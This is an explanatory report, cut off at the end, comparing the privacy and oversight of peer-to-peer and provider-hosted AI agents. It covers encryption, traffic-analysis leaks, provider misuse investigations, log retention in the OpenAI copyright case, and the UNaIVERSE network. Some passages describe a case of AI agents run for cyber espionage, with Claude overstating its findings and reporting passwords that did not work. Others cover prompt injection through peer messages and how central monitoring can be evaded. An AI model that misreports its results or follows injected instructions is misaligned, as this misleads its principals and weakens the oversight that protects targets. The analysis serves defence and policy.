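# Peer-to-peer and decentralised hosting of AI agents: privacy and oversight compared with client-server deployment

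## Client-server and peer-to-peer hosting, and what an encrypted channel protects

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, calling tools and exchanging messages. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's usual parts as one or more large language models, tools, memory and workflow logic. An agent that books a trip might send a prompt to a language model, get back a proposal to search for flights, run the search, save the results, and message an airline's agent about a fare. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal.

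In client-server hosting, users' programs send requests to machines that one operator runs. The best-known AI assistants work this way. In peer-to-peer hosting, each machine both offers and requests services and can contact the others directly. People who design peer-to-peer systems for agents mostly want privacy and independence. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes personal agents on phones and laptops that hand each other tasks without a central platform. But the operator of a central platform is also best placed to notice that an agent is doing harm and to switch it off. Whether moving to peer-to-peer improves privacy, and whether it weakens oversight, depends on which parts of the system move.

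### The layers of hosting

The word "hosting" covers at least five separate things:

- where the model computes, which for the largest models means a data centre, because few people own the processors;
- where the agent program sits, along with its memory, its files and any passwords it holds;
- who issues the identities by which other agents recognise it;
- who introduces the parties, meaning who tells one agent that another exists and how to reach it;
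- who carries the messages between them.

A person can run an agent program on their own laptop while the model it uses runs on a company's servers. Such an agent is "local" in the sense that its files stay on the laptop, but the company receives everything in each prompt.

*Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Architecture* (Camarillo, 2009), a survey for the Internet Architecture Board that predates language-model agents, makes a similar separation. It lists enrolment (how a machine gets valid credentials), peer discovery, indexing, storage, computation and message transport. Real peer-to-peer systems centralise some of these functions. Under the survey's definition, a system is peer-to-peer if its machines share their own resources to provide the service, and each machine both serves others and requests service. The definition allows a few exceptions, so a system with a central enrolment server still counts.

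Some engineers also distinguish hybrid peer-to-peer systems, which need a central entity to work, from pure ones, which keep working after the loss of any single peer. Napster, the early music-sharing service, was a hybrid because it kept its index of files on a central server. Early versions of Gnutella, a rival, were pure because each machine indexed only its own files. But the classification doesn't cover enrolment or discovery, so a network could qualify as pure even if one company decided who joined. That is probably the most useful thing to know about the label for oversight, since a party that controls admission can at least turn an agent away.

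Federation sits between the two: several operators run servers that connect to one another. Email works like this, and so does SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls. A caller's program requests the other person's address from its own domain's server, which queries the other domain's server. The call then runs directly between the two users' machines, so only the lookup is federated. Camarillo does not count SIP as peer-to-peer, because each user's program takes part only in its own calls, but does count P2PSIP, a variant in which users' machines store one another's contact details and answer lookups for strangers.

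The table sets out these designs for agents. Its entries are typical, and any one of them can change without changing the rest of its row.

| Design | Model and agent program | Identities | Introductions | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server | One operator's servers | The operator | The operator | The operator's servers |
| Local agent, rented model | Program at home, model on a provider's servers | Whichever service the agent joins | That service | Often that service's servers |
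| Federated | Several operators' servers | Each operator, for its own users | The operators' servers, asking one another | Those servers, or directly |
| Peer-to-peer with central enrolment | Members' machines | One enrolment server | Other members, or a central index | Directly, or through a relay |
| Peer-to-peer throughout | Members' machines | Each member, by generating a key | Other members | Directly, or through other members |

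Nobody has settled how to assign identities to AI agents. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the competing protocols for connecting agents, and leaves open whether central platforms should allocate identifiers or software should generate them from an agent's content and capabilities.

Decentralising one part of a system can centralise another. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham defines centralisation as one entity or a small group being able to exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from an internet function, and argues that attempts to remove it often only shift it elsewhere. Email is one of Nottingham's examples. Anyone may run a mail server, but fighting spam has made this so laborious that many people leave it to a large provider, and a small server has little recourse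 when a large one rejects its mail.

Agent hosting shows early signs of the same drift. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, crawled the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and found 1,424 distinct endpoints reachable over the internet. Anyone may host an endpoint, but Cloudflare fronted 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together fronted 75%. Dangol treats these figures as indicative because the registry changes fast and is partly experimental. A company that fronts a server also sees only the traffic to that server.

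Nottingham accepts some centralisation, because some functions cannot work without a centre and because a central structure gives the public a single place to focus its limited attention for oversight. Content moderation and censorship both depend on having such a place.

### How two home computers reach each other

Two parties that have never been in contact need a way to find each other, which engineers call the rendezvous problem. This step is hard to decentralise because, as Nottingham points out, a third party typically has to help at some point, even when the two parties communicate directly. Home computers also face a more mechanical obstacle.

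A home router shares one public internet address among all the devices behind it, a technique known as network address translation. When a laptop sends a packet out, the router notes in a table which device sent it. An incoming packet gets through only if it matches a recent entry, and the router drops everything else. That suits web browsing, where the laptop always speaks first. It also means that another person's agent cannot simply open a connection to an agent on the laptop. Trautwein, Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web*, describe the standard way round this:

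1. Each machine contacts a server on the open internet, which replies with the public address and port from which the request arrived.
2. The two machines swap those addresses through some service that both can already reach.
3. Both send packets to each other at nearly the same moment. Each outgoing packet creates an entry in the sender's own router, so the other side's packet passes for a reply and gets in. This is hole-punching.
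4. If that fails, a relay that both machines can reach forwards all their traffic for as long as the conversation lasts.

Hole-punching is least reliable with routers that assign a new public port for each destination, because the address the lookup server reported is not the one the peer needs.

The lookup server, the swapping service and the relay are usually central services, so even a "direct" connection tends to need a third party to set it up. The software library libp2p, which the file-sharing network IPFS and the cryptocurrency network Ethereum use, spreads these jobs over ordinary members. Members tell each other the addresses they see each other connecting from. Any publicly reachable member can act as a relay, but only for the introduction, which takes less than 500 bytes in each direction. One machine measures the round-trip time through the relay, sends a start signal, waits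 half that time and then dials, so both sides dial at about the same moment.

Trautwein and colleagues tested hole-punching on the live IPFS network in December 2022, with volunteers' machines reporting 6.25 million results. It worked in 70% of cases (± 7.1%) once the machines had found a relay and learnt their public addresses. The team found that those earlier steps failed in about 29% of attempts, which puts the chance of a direct connection from scratch nearer to one half. The true chance may be a little higher, because the 29% includes 8.1% from machines that reported several public addresses, which the team set aside as ambiguous. However, the 70% is probably an overestimate, because the volunteers were more technical than most users and the method could not find peers behind the strictest firewalls. When a direct connection fails, a full relay could still connect the two machines,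 but it would add delay and let its operator see who is in contact with whom. The libp2p design omits this fallback to save its members bandwidth, so it cannot guarantee a connection.

### Building an authenticated private channel

A relay, router or internet provider along the way can copy every packet, but the copies are unreadable if the packets are sent over an authenticated private channel. This is an encrypted connection in which each side has proved that it holds a known cryptographic key.

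The proof relies on a key pair, which is two linked numbers: a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares freely. The owner can use the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key. A valid signature shows where the message came from, but signing does not hide the message's contents.

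To hide the content, the two sides must agree on a shared secret over a line where others may be listening. The Diffie–Hellman exchange, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, lets them do this. For example, suppose two agents, whose principals are Alice and Bob, both use the public numbers p = 23 and g = 5. The notation "mod 23" means keeping only the remainder after division by 23.

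- Alice's agent picks the secret number 6 and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
- Bob's agent picks the secret number 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
- Alice's agent raises the number it received to its own secret power: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
- Bob's agent does the same: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both agents get 2 because both have computed 5 to the power 6 × 15, in a different order. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, and would have to find which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8 when divided by 23. With numbers this small, that takes a minute on paper. With a well-chosen prime of 600 digits or more, no publicly known method can find the power in a practical time on an ordinary computer. Many current systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, but the steps are the same. The agents then turn the shared number into a key for a fast cipher, which encrypts each message and attaches a check value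 so that the receiver can detect any change made in transit.

The exchange is still vulnerable because neither side can tell whose number it received. Suppose Mallory controls a relay between the two agents and picks the secret number 3, which gives 5³ mod 23 = 10. Mallory holds back the 8 and the 19 and sends 10 to both sides. Alice's agent computes 10⁶ mod 23 = 6, and Bob's agent computes 10¹⁵ mod 23 = 5. Mallory can compute both results too, since 8³ mod 23 = 6 and 19³ mod 23 = 5. Mallory can then decrypt everything from Alice's agent with one key, read or rewrite it, encrypt it again with the other key and pass it along. Both agents have a working encrypted connection and see no sign of the interception.

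To prevent this attack, each agent uses its long-term private key to sign the number it sent followed by the number it received. Alice's agent sent 8 and received 10, so it signs (8, 10). Bob's agent received 10 and sent 19, so it will accept only Alice's signature on (10, 19). Mallory cannot produce that signature without Alice's private key. If Mallory forwards Alice's genuine signature on (8, 10) instead, Bob's agent rejects it and closes the connection.

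All this assumes that Bob's agent already has Alice's true public key. If Mallory supplied that key as well, the check succeeds but proves nothing. On the web, certificate authorities are organisations that vouch that a key belongs to a given site. Peer-to-peer designs often do without them. In the architecture that Wang and colleagues propose, an agent's identifier can be a hash of its public key, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute. Anyone who has the right identifier can then check the key against it. The identifier must still come from a trustworthy source, because a dishonest introducer can hand out the wrong one.

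The two agents use the secrets 6 and 15 for one conversation, and both should delete them when it ends. Someone who steals Alice's long-term key a year later can pose as Alice but cannot use the key to decrypt recordings of old conversations.

What an encrypted channel protects also depends on where it ends. If Alice's and Bob's agents each have an encrypted connection to a server, someone intercepting either connection cannot read the messages, but the server can. With end-to-end encryption, the agents run the key exchange with each other, and the server forwards data it cannot decrypt. A central server can therefore carry messages without being able to read them, while relays in a decentralised network may well be able to read them if its designers encrypted only the individual links.

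### What the channel protects, and for how long

A correctly built channel keeps content secret in transit, exposes tampering, and assures each side that the other holds a particular private key. As of December 2026, how long that secrecy will last is in some doubt. Early that month, after AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Many of the key exchanges and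 signatures in everyday use rely on one of these two.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, declined to name the algorithms, and stressed that there was no immediate threat. Whitehouse also said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that people who use reputable services with automatic updates would get it without doing anything. A small agent network that runs its own cryptography has to add this protection itself. Replacing the key exchange is the urgent part, because breaking it makes every recorded conversation readable, however old, whereas breaking a signature scheme allows impersonation only from then on.

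### What the channel leaves exposed

Encryption hides a message's content but not its metadata, which includes who sent it to whom, when, and how large it was. Size remains visible because the encrypted data is as large as the original plus a constant, as McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak*. Hosted language models usually send their answers a few words at a time, so packet sizes and the gaps between packets show roughly how long each piece of the answer is and when it was sent. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, recorded this traffic from 28 commercial models and trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. They projected that if one conversation in 10,000 were on this topic, the classifiers could flag between 5% and 20% of those conversations for 17 of the models, with no false alarms. Padding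 the packets, sending words in batches and injecting dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it.

Teams of agents leak information in the same way. Pouryousef and colleagues trained classifiers that identified which of ten kinds of task a team was working on with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. In this laboratory setting, the classifiers had seen labelled examples of every kind of task, and all the agents ran the same small model. A real eavesdropper would face tasks outside the list, but would usually also see internet addresses, which the experiment withheld.

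In Dangol's analysis, a network observer sees the endpoints, timing and volume of the messages on its links, a relay sees the same for the messages it forwards, and a registry, the service that lists members and helps them find each other, sees the lookups. None of them needs to decrypt anything. Dangol therefore treats secrecy of content and privacy of contacts as independent properties, and a network can fully protect content without protecting contacts at all. Peer-to-peer hosting also adds a leak, because each side of a direct connection learns the other's internet address, which only the operator would see in a client-server system.

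An encrypted channel does not protect messages at its endpoints, the machines or programs where they exist unencrypted. Malicious software on Alice's laptop can read a message before her agent encrypts it. Bob's agent can log the message or publish it. It can also, as a routine step, copy the message into a prompt for a model that a company hosts. The company then has the text, and the encryption between the two agents does not affect what happens to it. Trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that the machine's owner is not meant to read, are one attempt to reduce this exposure.

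A valid signature does not make a message safe to act on. Agents pass text from their peers to a language model, which may follow a sentence in that text as if it were an order from the principal. Wang and colleagues include harmful instructions and the theft of private context among the dangers from malicious peers, and contrast this with older file-sharing networks, where a downloader could check a file against its hash. No comparable check exists for whether an agent carried out a task properly. An encrypted channel delivers a harmful instruction intact and in private, with good evidence of which key sent it. Filters along the route cannot read the instruction and so cannot catch it, which puts privacy in direct conflict with oversight.

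The evidence identifies only a key. Making a key pair takes almost no effort, so one party can make thousands and pose as that many independent members, which is called a Sybil attack. An injured person also can't tell from a key which person or company to pursue. Someone has to record that link and be willing to disclose it, which makes them a kind of central party.

### Six questions for any system of agents

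"Decentralised" and "encrypted" leave most of this open. The answers to six questions fill it in:

1. Where does the model run?
2. Who issues identities?
3. Who introduces the parties?
4. Who carries the messages?
5. Who can read or record them?
6. Who can stop an agent?

Several parties can often stop an agent. A model provider can refuse its prompts, an enrolment server can withdraw its credentials, a registry can delist it, a relay can stop forwarding its traffic, and the owner of the machine can shut the program down. In a client-server system, one operator may be able to do all of these. In a peer-to-peer network where members run their own models and generate their own keys, the machine's owner may be the only one who can stop the agent.

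## Agents run by a provider: what the company can see, keep and stop

Anthropic and OpenAI both run AI models on their own servers for customers worldwide, and both have disclosed much about what this lets them do. Anthropic chose to disclose it in reports on customers who misused its models, while OpenAI did so mostly under pressure, in a copyright lawsuit where its users' conversations became evidence.

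### A spying campaign run through one company's model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate the agents did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning a network to attacking it.

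Each time an agent called the model, Anthropic's servers received a request, so the company could study the content, timing and volume of the requests together. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several every second, which no person could do by hand. Far more data went into the model than text came out, a sign that it was sorting through stolen files rather than writing explanations for a reader. Anthropic gives these figures as evidence that the agents worked largely alone. It says it detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long.

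During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to go through the data. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks in its traffic and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

All this came too late for some targets, since Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. It did not publish the date on which the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long the group went unnoticed. Ten days is also a long time when, in Anthropic's examples, agents found and exploited a weakness in one to four hours and copied and sorted a database in two to six. Banning accounts during the investigation therefore probably mattered more than finishing it. Apart from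 any monitoring, Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

### Stolen keys and outside tips

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and gives a better idea of how long misuse can last. Several cases involved stolen API keys, the secret strings that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whose account to charge. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, targeting European political parties, media outlets,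 think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

Three weeks is ample time for this kind of attack. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Stolen keys also undermine one of the main advantages of central hosting, that the operator knows its customers. Anthropic issues the keys and can look up each one's owner, but the owner may not know that someone else is using it, so an investigator who starts from the account record finds the victim of the theft. The provider can still cancel the key, but this also cuts off the legitimate customer until they install a new one.

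Anthropic had more success with influence operations, in which people use fake accounts or news sites to manipulate public debate. A social network usually sees such an operation only once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see it earlier, while someone is planning the campaign and writing the material. In one case it traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account, which it linked to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it built a real audience. The ban may be only part of the reason, because most of the influence material Anthropic found drew little genuine interest anyway.

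A Russian-run account was producing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, which broadcast it daily. The prompts passed through Anthropic's servers, but the company identified the network only after a tip from outside researchers, the All Eyes on Wagner project.

These reports can't show what share of misuse a provider catches. The 2026 report includes only cases that somebody noticed, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical. The company's report on the espionage campaign also doesn't include the number of legitimate customers its detectors flag or suspend by mistake, which would help readers weigh the drawbacks of such monitoring.

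In one espionage case in the 2026 report, Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and knew that one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job at another. Some of this may have come from public sources. But a person's history with an AI agent could easily contain similar information, and an agent that handles someone's email and files would pass on much more. The access that investigators use against spies also covers everyone else's conversations, for as long as the company keeps them.

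### What a provider keeps

Retention depends on the product and the contract. OpenAI's practices are unusually well documented because lawyers have questioned its representatives under oath. The New York Times and other publishers suing the company say that it keeps recent conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage, where they are much harder to search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A lawyer for OpenAI told the court in May 2026 that for 30 days the company holds even material marked for deletion, so that it can go back to it.

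The publishers' account of OpenAI's logs, together with OpenAI's own statements to the court, shows how much depends on the type of customer:

- If a consumer leaves a ChatGPT conversation in their history, OpenAI compresses it and keeps it beyond the 30 days.
- If a consumer deletes a conversation, or turns off the setting that saves it, OpenAI eventually destroys it. The publishers count billions of these.
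- OpenAI destroyed nearly all its logs from the API, the interface through which other companies' software, including many agents, uses its models.
- For ChatGPT Enterprise, which it sells to large organisations, OpenAI told the court that it does not possess or control the logs.

Some API customers also have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider promises not to store their prompts or the model's answers. This limits anyone's ability to review past exchanges. But the provider's machines still process the unencrypted text, so the company can screen a request on arrival and refuse it, unless the machines are set up so that their operator cannot read the text.

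A provider that stores nothing loses most of its ability to investigate. In the espionage case, Anthropic detected activity that had continued over time and then spent ten days mapping it. Without stored conversations, it would have had to rely on account details, billing records and whatever its filters flagged at the time. The customer may keep its own logs, but these are little help if the customer is causing the harm. A 30-day window is a compromise between shorter retention and better investigation. It would have covered all of the three-week case above, but only just covered the month-long one.

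Staff at these companies also read some of the stored data. Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team that investigates suspected misuse and passes its findings to the people who build the automatic detectors. A customer comparing providers can learn little about staff access from their privacy promises about storage, and would need to ask about it separately.

### When a court wants the conversations

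The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The dispute is partly about how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles in its answers, and users' conversations are the obvious evidence. The publishers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting this evidence, as Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) noted in *Order*. On 13 May 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to keep, until further order of the court, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

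The order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. Because of a lawsuit between other parties, conversations that users had deleted and expected to disappear within about a month were now stored indefinitely. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the order an overreach, and the company appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who left the order in place that June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

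That duty has since ended. In the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the two sides agreed that OpenAI could return to its normal deletions from 26 September 2025. There were two exceptions:

- OpenAI must keep the logs that it had already set aside, apart from those of requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
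- It must go on saving logs from accounts associated with about 90 web domains that the publishers listed, wherever the requests come from.

So if users in Paris and Chicago had each deleted the same conversation in the summer of 2025, OpenAI could have erased the Paris copy but had to keep the Chicago one. In October 2025, The New York Times was still demanding a specific set of user data from April to September of that year, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

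In a second dispute, the publishers asked OpenAI to hand over a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million. It later objected to producing all 20 million and proposed searching them for conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang rejected that proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. Another order gave the same logs to a separate group of plaintiffs in a class action, and OpenAI objected to both orders in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

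Stein upheld the orders in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations unrelated to the news could still matter because OpenAI's defence is fair use, an exception in US law that permits some copying, and ordinary use of ChatGPT could bear on whether the exception applies. Wang considered users' privacy and found it sufficiently protected because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the material.

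Removing the details was difficult to do well. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang estimated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January. People tell a chatbot about their jobs, illnesses and families in ordinary sentences, and a few such facts can identify someone even without a name. Removing all of them makes the text much less useful as evidence. Dane Stuckey of OpenAI argued publicly that the demand did not fit the company's privacy standards, and promised to fight any attempt to make the conversations public. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang still ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce a further 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing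 protected text.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and so had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20-million sample. They also say OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already built tools to do so. OpenAI rejects these accusations. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), and pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on providing evidence.

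The court does not appear to have ruled on that request. On 2 November 2026 the parties were also still waiting for a summary judgment, a decision on the main legal questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Users had little control over any of this. A zero-retention agreement exempted a customer from the 2025 order, which is strong evidence that data a provider never stores is safer than data it promises to delete. But only certain API customers had that option. Someone using ChatGPT at home could only delete their conversations, with no guarantee that OpenAI would erase them. The dispute also shows that central records can make a company accountable. The publishers could identify OpenAI, obtain orders against it and question its representatives. If ChatGPT's answers had come from thousands of unconnected home computers,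 the publishers would have had no comparable set of logs to request.

### The case for and against one operator

The best argument for central hosting is that one organisation can connect events that look unrelated to everyone else. Each company the espionage group attacked could see, at most, an intrusion into its own network, while Anthropic could see about 30 targets, the instructions behind the attacks and the accounts that issued them. It could block those accounts and warn organisations that might not have known they were under attack.

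Safeguards are also easier to fix when a provider runs the model. When Anthropic improves a classifier on its servers, it can use the new version to check every customer's requests from then on. If people run their own copies of a model, each of them has to install an improved filter, and someone who is misusing the model has good reason not to. A provider can also close an account in seconds without the user's cooperation. Central updates and account suspensions are both examples of the single point of oversight that Nottingham describes.

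However, a central store of conversations is an obvious target. In the cases that Anthropic describes, attackers stole keys from customers and never broke into Anthropic. But one Russian-speaking group did steal from a shared store, getting into an AI vendor's testing system and taking the keys it held for several model providers. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A successful break-in at a large provider could expose the private affairs of millions of people, rather than the files of one laptop owner.

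A single operator also decides what counts as misuse. Anthropic sorts the operations in its 2026 report into seven areas of harm. Most people would want a company to act on biological misuse or fraud. Another area is distillation, which means training a different model on Claude's answers. Distillation threatens Anthropic's own business, though there may also be good security reasons to prevent it. The same monitoring serves both the public's interests and the company's, and customers can't accept one use and refuse the other. A government that wanted to suppress lawful political writing could use the same monitoring, since a system that recognises covert propaganda has to examine political text in general.

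If a provider's servers go down, or the company closes or withdraws a model, every agent that depends on that provider or model stops or has to move. A person who runs a model at home is affected by fewer company decisions, but probably by more hardware failures.

How much privacy is worth giving up for oversight depends on what the agent can do. If an agent can attack thirty organisations at once, having someone able to notice and intervene seems worth a considerable loss of privacy. The same loss is much harder to justify for an agent that helps someone write to their doctor. Providers mostly can't tell the two apart without looking at the content, so monitoring for attacks also reduces the privacy of harmless users. Retention is the easiest part of this trade-off to adjust, because a provider can screen requests as they arrive and quickly delete those that look harmless. But some attack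 campaigns look harmless for weeks, so the provider may delete records it later needs.

### One provider sees one part of the exchange

The argument for central hosting also depends on the provider being able to see enough. Anthropic acknowledged in its espionage report that it could see only the use of Claude, and in its 2026 report that it can no longer see an influence operation once it is live. It then relies on public reporting, outside researchers and data from other platforms.

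OpenAI has faced the same limit. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for making videos, apparently with other companies' models. OpenAI could ban the accounts that wrote the prompts, but the ban had no effect on the video services. Its next report of the same name (2026) notes more generally that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report similarly used agents to check the findings of several models.

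Exchanges between agents divide the evidence further. Suppose Alice's agent runs on one company's model and Bob's on another's. Bob tells his agent to get a confidential document from Alice's firm and pass it to a third agent, hosted by a third company, for publication. Bob's agent asks Alice's agent for the document and gives a plausible reason.

Alice's provider sees a polite request from a business contact, followed by a reply with an attachment. The third company sees a customer publishing a file. Only Bob's provider has the instruction that explains the other two events, and it may not know that the document was confidential, because that fact is in Alice's files. If Alice's provider becomes suspicious, it can suspend only the agent of Alice, the victim. Each company is a central operator with full access to its own customer's conversations, but none of them can see the whole theft.

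The companies could pool their records. Anthropic already shares findings with industry partners after it disrupts an operation, which helps others to recognise the same group later. But to catch Bob in the act, the three providers would have to compare live conversations, including those of people nobody suspects. That would restore the single view of activity across providers that the argument for central hosting relies on, but it would also create a much larger collection of private data that someone could steal or a court could demand.

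An agent program that runs on its owner's machine and calls a cloud model leaves a smaller gap of the same kind, because the provider doesn't see files the program never sends or anything it does between prompts.

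## UNaIVERSE: a peer-to-peer network of people and AI agents

Researchers at the University of Siena in Italy have built a network where people and AI agents can connect without going through a large provider (Melacci, Di Maio and colleagues, 2025, *UNaIVERSE*). Each agent runs on its owner's machine, which can be anything from a server to a small low-power device, and sends encrypted messages directly to other agents. People join through a web browser, and the platform treats them as agents too. Members gather in communities called Worlds, each with its own rules.

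The platform puts the agent program and most of the message traffic on members' own machines. Each owner decides where the model runs, because an agent can contain anything that takes inputs and returns outputs, from a neural network to a set of hand-written rules. Identities remain centralised, though, and whoever runs a World has a great deal of power over the agents in it.

UNaIVERSE is still at an early stage. Its developers joke in the README for version 0.1.16 that the software will always be an alpha or beta version.

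### The case against client-server AI

Melacci and colleagues are worried about privacy, the concentration of control and the energy that AI uses. People post personal data on social networks and type sensitive details into language models. A small number of companies receive most of this data and also control the most capable AI systems. A central server is also a single point of failure, and because the client and server roles are fixed, two clients can't coordinate directly.

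The group accepts that client-server systems make coordination simpler, let the operator see the whole system and allow one policy to apply to everyone. Anthropic relied on these advantages when it investigated the espionage campaign. In UNaIVERSE, each World is supposed to govern itself. It can include people or agents who assess members' performance, check that they follow the rules and keep a history of the community. This preserves some oversight but divides it among the Worlds, so nobody can see across all of them.

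The privacy argument is partly about how AI systems learn. The Siena group promotes what it calls Collectionless AI, in which agents learn continuously from what they observe and from each other, without accumulating large datasets. If a company never collects a dataset, nobody can steal it and no court can obtain it. But an agent can retain information without storing the original. In one of the group's demonstration Worlds, a student agent tries to learn to repeat Wikipedia's definition of "cat" while seeing one piece of text at a time and storing none of it. An agent that succeeds has kept the definition in its model's parameters, and it could presumably do the same with a private message.

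The energy argument has the least evidence. Melacci and colleagues point out that human thought needs only a few dozen watts, and hope that small devices that learn over time could be much more efficient than today's large models. They may be right, but they publish no energy measurements. Moving a model from a data centre to a laptop doesn't save energy by itself and may use more, because a data centre can process many people's requests together on the same chips. The saving would have to come from smaller models or more efficient learning, which a company could also use in a data centre.

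### Following one agent into a World

Suppose Alice has a small neural network that she wants to teach to recognise handwritten digits. One of the group's demonstration Worlds is a class for agents like hers. Her agent would join it as follows:

1. Alice creates a free account on the UNaIVERSE website and generates an authentication token, a secret string that she gives to her agent program.
2. The project's root server, which handles authentication for the whole network, issues the agent with further tokens that expire after a limited time. The agent attaches one to every message it sends.
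3. The agent connects to the public network, where it can contact other agents and Worlds.
4. It contacts the class. The World's software requests the agent's profile, which lists its properties, skills and past achievements, and checks it.
5. The World admits the agent as a student. It sends back the rules for students, some Python code, and the addresses of the World's private network.
6. The agent drops its public connection to the World and reconnects over the private network. The World then announces the newcomer to the other members.

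An agent can belong to only one World at a time. It can also join none and act as a "lone wolf", answering requests from other agents on the public network. Two agents that meet this way first exchange profiles, and connect only if at least one can process what the other produces.

Inside the World, Alice's agent can message one member directly or broadcast to all members by publishing a message under a topic, without needing to know who they are. This is efficient for streaming lessons to a class, but if the World admits strangers, they receive the broadcasts too.

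The networking code uses libp2p, which IPFS also uses. Melacci and colleagues also considered a simpler design in which ordinary client and server programs swap roles as needed. They concluded that this design works for small networks that rarely change, but not when agents come and go or are behind home routers that block incoming connections.

Each recipient checks the sender's token without contacting the root server. Melacci and colleagues don't give the token's format. Usually, the server signs each token so that anyone with the server's public key can check it. A secure token would also have to be tied to the sender's key. Otherwise, Bob's agent could copy the token from a message from Alice's agent and pose as her agent until the token expired. Melacci and colleagues do say that the check confirms that the sender matches its claimed identity.

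Checking tokens locally is good for privacy. If recipients had to ask the root server about every message, the server would learn who was in contact with whom. Local checking also means that a brief failure of the root server needn't interrupt conversations between agents that already hold valid tokens. The drawback is that the project can't cut off a harmful agent immediately. If tokens lasted an hour, for example, and the project closed a fraudster's account just after issuing one, other agents would go on accepting the fraudster's messages for the rest of the hour, unless the project also sent them a list of cancelled tokens.

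### What a role allows

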